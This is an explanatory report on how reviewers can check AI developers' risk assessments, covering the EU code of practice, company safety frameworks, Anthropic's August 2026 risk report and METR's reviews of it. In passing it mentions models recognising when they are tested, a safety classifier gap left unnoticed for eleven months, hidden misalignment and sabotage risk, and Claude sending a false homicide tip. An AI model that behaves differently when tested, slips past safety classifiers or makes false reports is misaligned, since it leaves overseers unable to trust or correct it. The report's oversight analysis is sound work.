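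Dates can be missing, so the fifth check can also use the estimates closest to the line. If nobody adjusted them, roughly as many should fall just above the line as just below it. With ten such estimates, nine or more would fall below by chance only about 1% of the time. An excess below the line can be innocent, because teams add safeguards until a scenario passes, so the reviewer should look for the same pattern in the estimates from before safeguards.

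### Whether a second team would agree

A more demanding test is to have another team repeat the work. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a European study in which seven teams each did a full risk analysis of the same ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of the accidents' frequencies and consequences differed widely. The teams that used probabilities still largely agreed on how to rank the accidents, but ranking without probabilities could lead to completely different conclusions.

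This agreement is encouraging for a method meant for sorting, but it comes from a single site with familiar equipment. Two teams screening an AI model would have less shared experience and would probably agree less.

The share of matching decisions can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two teams each screen 50 scenarios and set aside 40. They reach the same decision on 40 of the 50, or 80%, which sounds good. But two teams that each picked 40 scenarios at random would agree on about 68%. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

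(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Each team kept ten scenarios for further work, and only five of them were the same. The reviewer should therefore look at the ten scenarios on which the teams disagreed, and ask whether they used different evidence or read the same evidence differently.

Outside teams have begun to assess AI developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One team covered all four companies, so the pilot can't show how closely two teams assessing the same company would agree.

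### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers much of what a reviewer needs:

| Check | What a developer does under the code |
|---|---|
| Scope | Describes the versions it offers and how it expects people to use them |
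| Splitting | Decides whether the overall risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk |
| Frequencies | Explains its assumptions and uncertainties, and supplies at least five random samples from each relevant test |
| Safeguards | Describes their limitations, and compares the risk with safeguards to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do |
| Thresholds | Confirms its framework at least two weeks before release |
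| Dropped scenarios | Describes how it identified risks, and cannot leave out those that the code specifies |
| Reopening | Lists foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold |

The rule on thresholds is the weakest because a developer has usually seen most of its test results by two weeks before release, and could still set a threshold just above them. But it must date and explain every later change to its framework, so a reviewer can see when a threshold changed. The reviewer also has to check separately whether the safeguards could fail together, because a list of each one's limitations doesn't show that.

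The rules on reopening are stricter. A developer must update its report if the model gains new tools or abilities, if people start using it in materially different ways, or if a serious incident or near miss involves it or a similar model. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month.

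Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice estimate the probability and severity of each risk, in words or numbers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance, because companies have typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. But developers can still use tiers based on the model's capabilities to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they don't have to include risk estimates in those tiers.

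Suppose a developer estimates a 2% to 5% chance of €1 billion in damage and finds that its model has not reached the next capability tier. The developer has to take the estimate into account and justify its tiers, but it can release the model without saying what probability would have stopped the release, so a reviewer should ask for that number.

The code also includes a first pass, in which developers run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of training, and the results can lead to a full assessment. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's frameworks have similar steps. Microsoft first runs a quick set of tests for early signs of dangerous abilities and studies the model in more depth if it finds any. NVIDIA starts with a preliminary risk assessment and requires a detailed one for models in its higher risk categories.

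A first pass that covers only a model's abilities can miss scenarios that depend on how people use it. For example, a model of ordinary ability could pass every early test even though an emergency dispatch centre could not run without it.

### Frameworks with thresholds but no likelihoods

Most developers' frameworks would stop a reviewer at the third check, because they contain no frequencies to trace. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers, five of which had published a framework by autumn 2025:

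| Developer | How the framework sets thresholds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Abilities described in words, with one more quantitative threshold each, for AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Abilities described in words, such as fully automating the work of an AI research team |
| Meta | Whether the model gives significant help with a catastrophe, or makes one possible that otherwise would not be |
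| xAI | Scores on two tests |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No public framework found |

xAI's numbers show why a quantitative threshold is not necessarily a likelihood. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute found that neither number was tied to a scenario or to particular safeguards. If each restricted question had a 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, independently of the others, someone who asked 59 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one answer. How much harm that answer could do depends on the question.

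In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores are low partly because companies have not adopted what their competitors already do, but more than half of the marks each company lost were for things that no company did well.

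In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. They found that the companies often didn't say what they meant by risk, why they had chosen their thresholds, or how a test result related to severity and likelihood. They recommend that developers make this last link explicit and keep their tiers consistent, so that the same tier means a similar level of risk for cyberattacks as for biological weapons.

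The comparison favoured company frameworks on some points. They often provide for outside testing of models, which the standards rarely mention, and some cover incident reporting, which the general risk standards don't address explicitly. The standards are also abstract and slow to change. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, and a developer releasing a new model every four months would release 15 between reviews.

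The harshest of these assessments comes from MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI likely to end in disaster. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examined five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much risk was acceptable after all precautions, or how to estimate the risk that remained. The paper calls for developers to estimate that remaining risk, as well as the chances that they fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, fail to detect it, or fail to find an adequate safeguard. If these three failures were independent and had chances of 10%, 10% and 20%, at least one would occur 35% of the time.

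Collman and colleagues' clearest example is a fault in how developers drop scenarios. Anthropic's 2025 policy acknowledged possible risks from highly persuasive AI but left them out of its commitments because Anthropic did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted the omission if Anthropic had supported a claim that the risk was below some percentage. A poorly understood scenario should be studied further or decided on the basis of its severity, but never screened out because it is poorly understood.

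Collman and colleagues accept that critics would attack any number a company published, and consider this part of the reason to publish one. They also say that companies have a strong incentive not to, since an honest figure might scare off investors. But their critique covers old versions, and at least Anthropic has since begun to publish its reasoning about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Applying the checks to Anthropic's August 2026 report

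Under the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy at any time, so readers mostly have to trust it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

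Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states likelihoods in words. For example, it argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that Anthropic's models probably don't have seriously harmful tendencies that run through their behaviour and have gone unnoticed. It considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such tendencies. One reviewer might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 1,000, a 50-fold difference, so anyone using these ratings should first settle what the words mean.

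The report does well on scope. It covers a stated period, February to July 2026, and includes both named models and some the company had not released.

A harder check is whether the lines of evidence are independent. Anthropic gives four for its judgement that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Alone, each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose a sceptic starts at even odds, and each line of evidence alone would cut the odds to a third. If the four are independent, the chance of hidden misalignment falls to about 1%. If they would all miss the same problems, it could still be 25%.

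A model that recognises when it is being tested is a possible blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but can't count as independent, because the models under assessment are Claude models.

Anthropic updated two thresholds after its previous risk report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. It published the changes, as a company should, and they may be improvements. A reviewer should still apply the old thresholds to the new results and see whether any decision differs.

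Safeguards need constant testing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of the classifiers it uses to detect dangerous requests had a gap that it had failed to notice for eleven months. As a result, the company raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If a gap like that completely disabled a filter for 11 months out of 24, the filter's failure probability would be at least 46%, and a screening could credit it with reducing the risk by a factor of only about 2.

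The post also reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less sure of it, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. In a screening, that would be a reason to treat the estimate as expired.

### METR's reviews and Anthropic's reply

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR considered, among other things, whether the report gave adequate information and whether its analysis was rigorous. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. METR was more critical of Anthropic's February report on automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found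 that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

The later dispute over the August report was about a single number. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

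In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private report. Its central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

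METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the investigation, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

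The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR also estimated from test scores that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too wide to show whether the company is above or below 2. "Not yet" fairly described Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out that the range extended above 2, which a decision-maker most needed to know.

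A safety margin, which the EU code requires, would have avoided the argument. If Anthropic had agreed in advance to take precautions at 1.5, a central estimate just below 2 would have triggered them.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 staff, but Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

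Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risk. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

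Publishing exactly what makes AI research faster could be dangerous, but redacting it means the public has to take METR's word. Regulators who can read the full version under confidentiality rules could check the work without spreading the details.

The terms of a review can matter as much as its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* working only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even an unused right to block publication weakens the evidence from published reviews, because readers can't know whether a company has blocked others.

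### What auditors can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission the widest access. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by requesting documents, evaluating models and imposing fines. Developers that follow the code also give the Commission's AI Office their full reports, with only the redactions that national security law requires, so the office has what a reviewer needs for most of the seven checks. It may not have enough staff to read the reports. When the code came out in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

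Developers also have to report serious incidents under the code:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

These reports must include the chain of events and any related pattern of near misses that the developer has found, so they could supply some of the precursor counts that AI screenings lack. But the deadlines run from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement. Anthropic, for example, learned of Claude's false homicide tip 72 days after Claude sent it. A developer that rarely looks for incidents can meet the deadlines and still leave incidents unreported, so an auditor should ask how it searches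 for them.

American state laws give outsiders less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

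A developer with vague thresholds can pass an audit every year if the auditor checks it only against its own framework. METR (2025) offers developers a template framework based on the EU code and SB 53, but warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. To judge the risk as well as the paperwork, an auditor should ask for the dated estimates, the joint tests of safeguards and the list of dropped scenarios.
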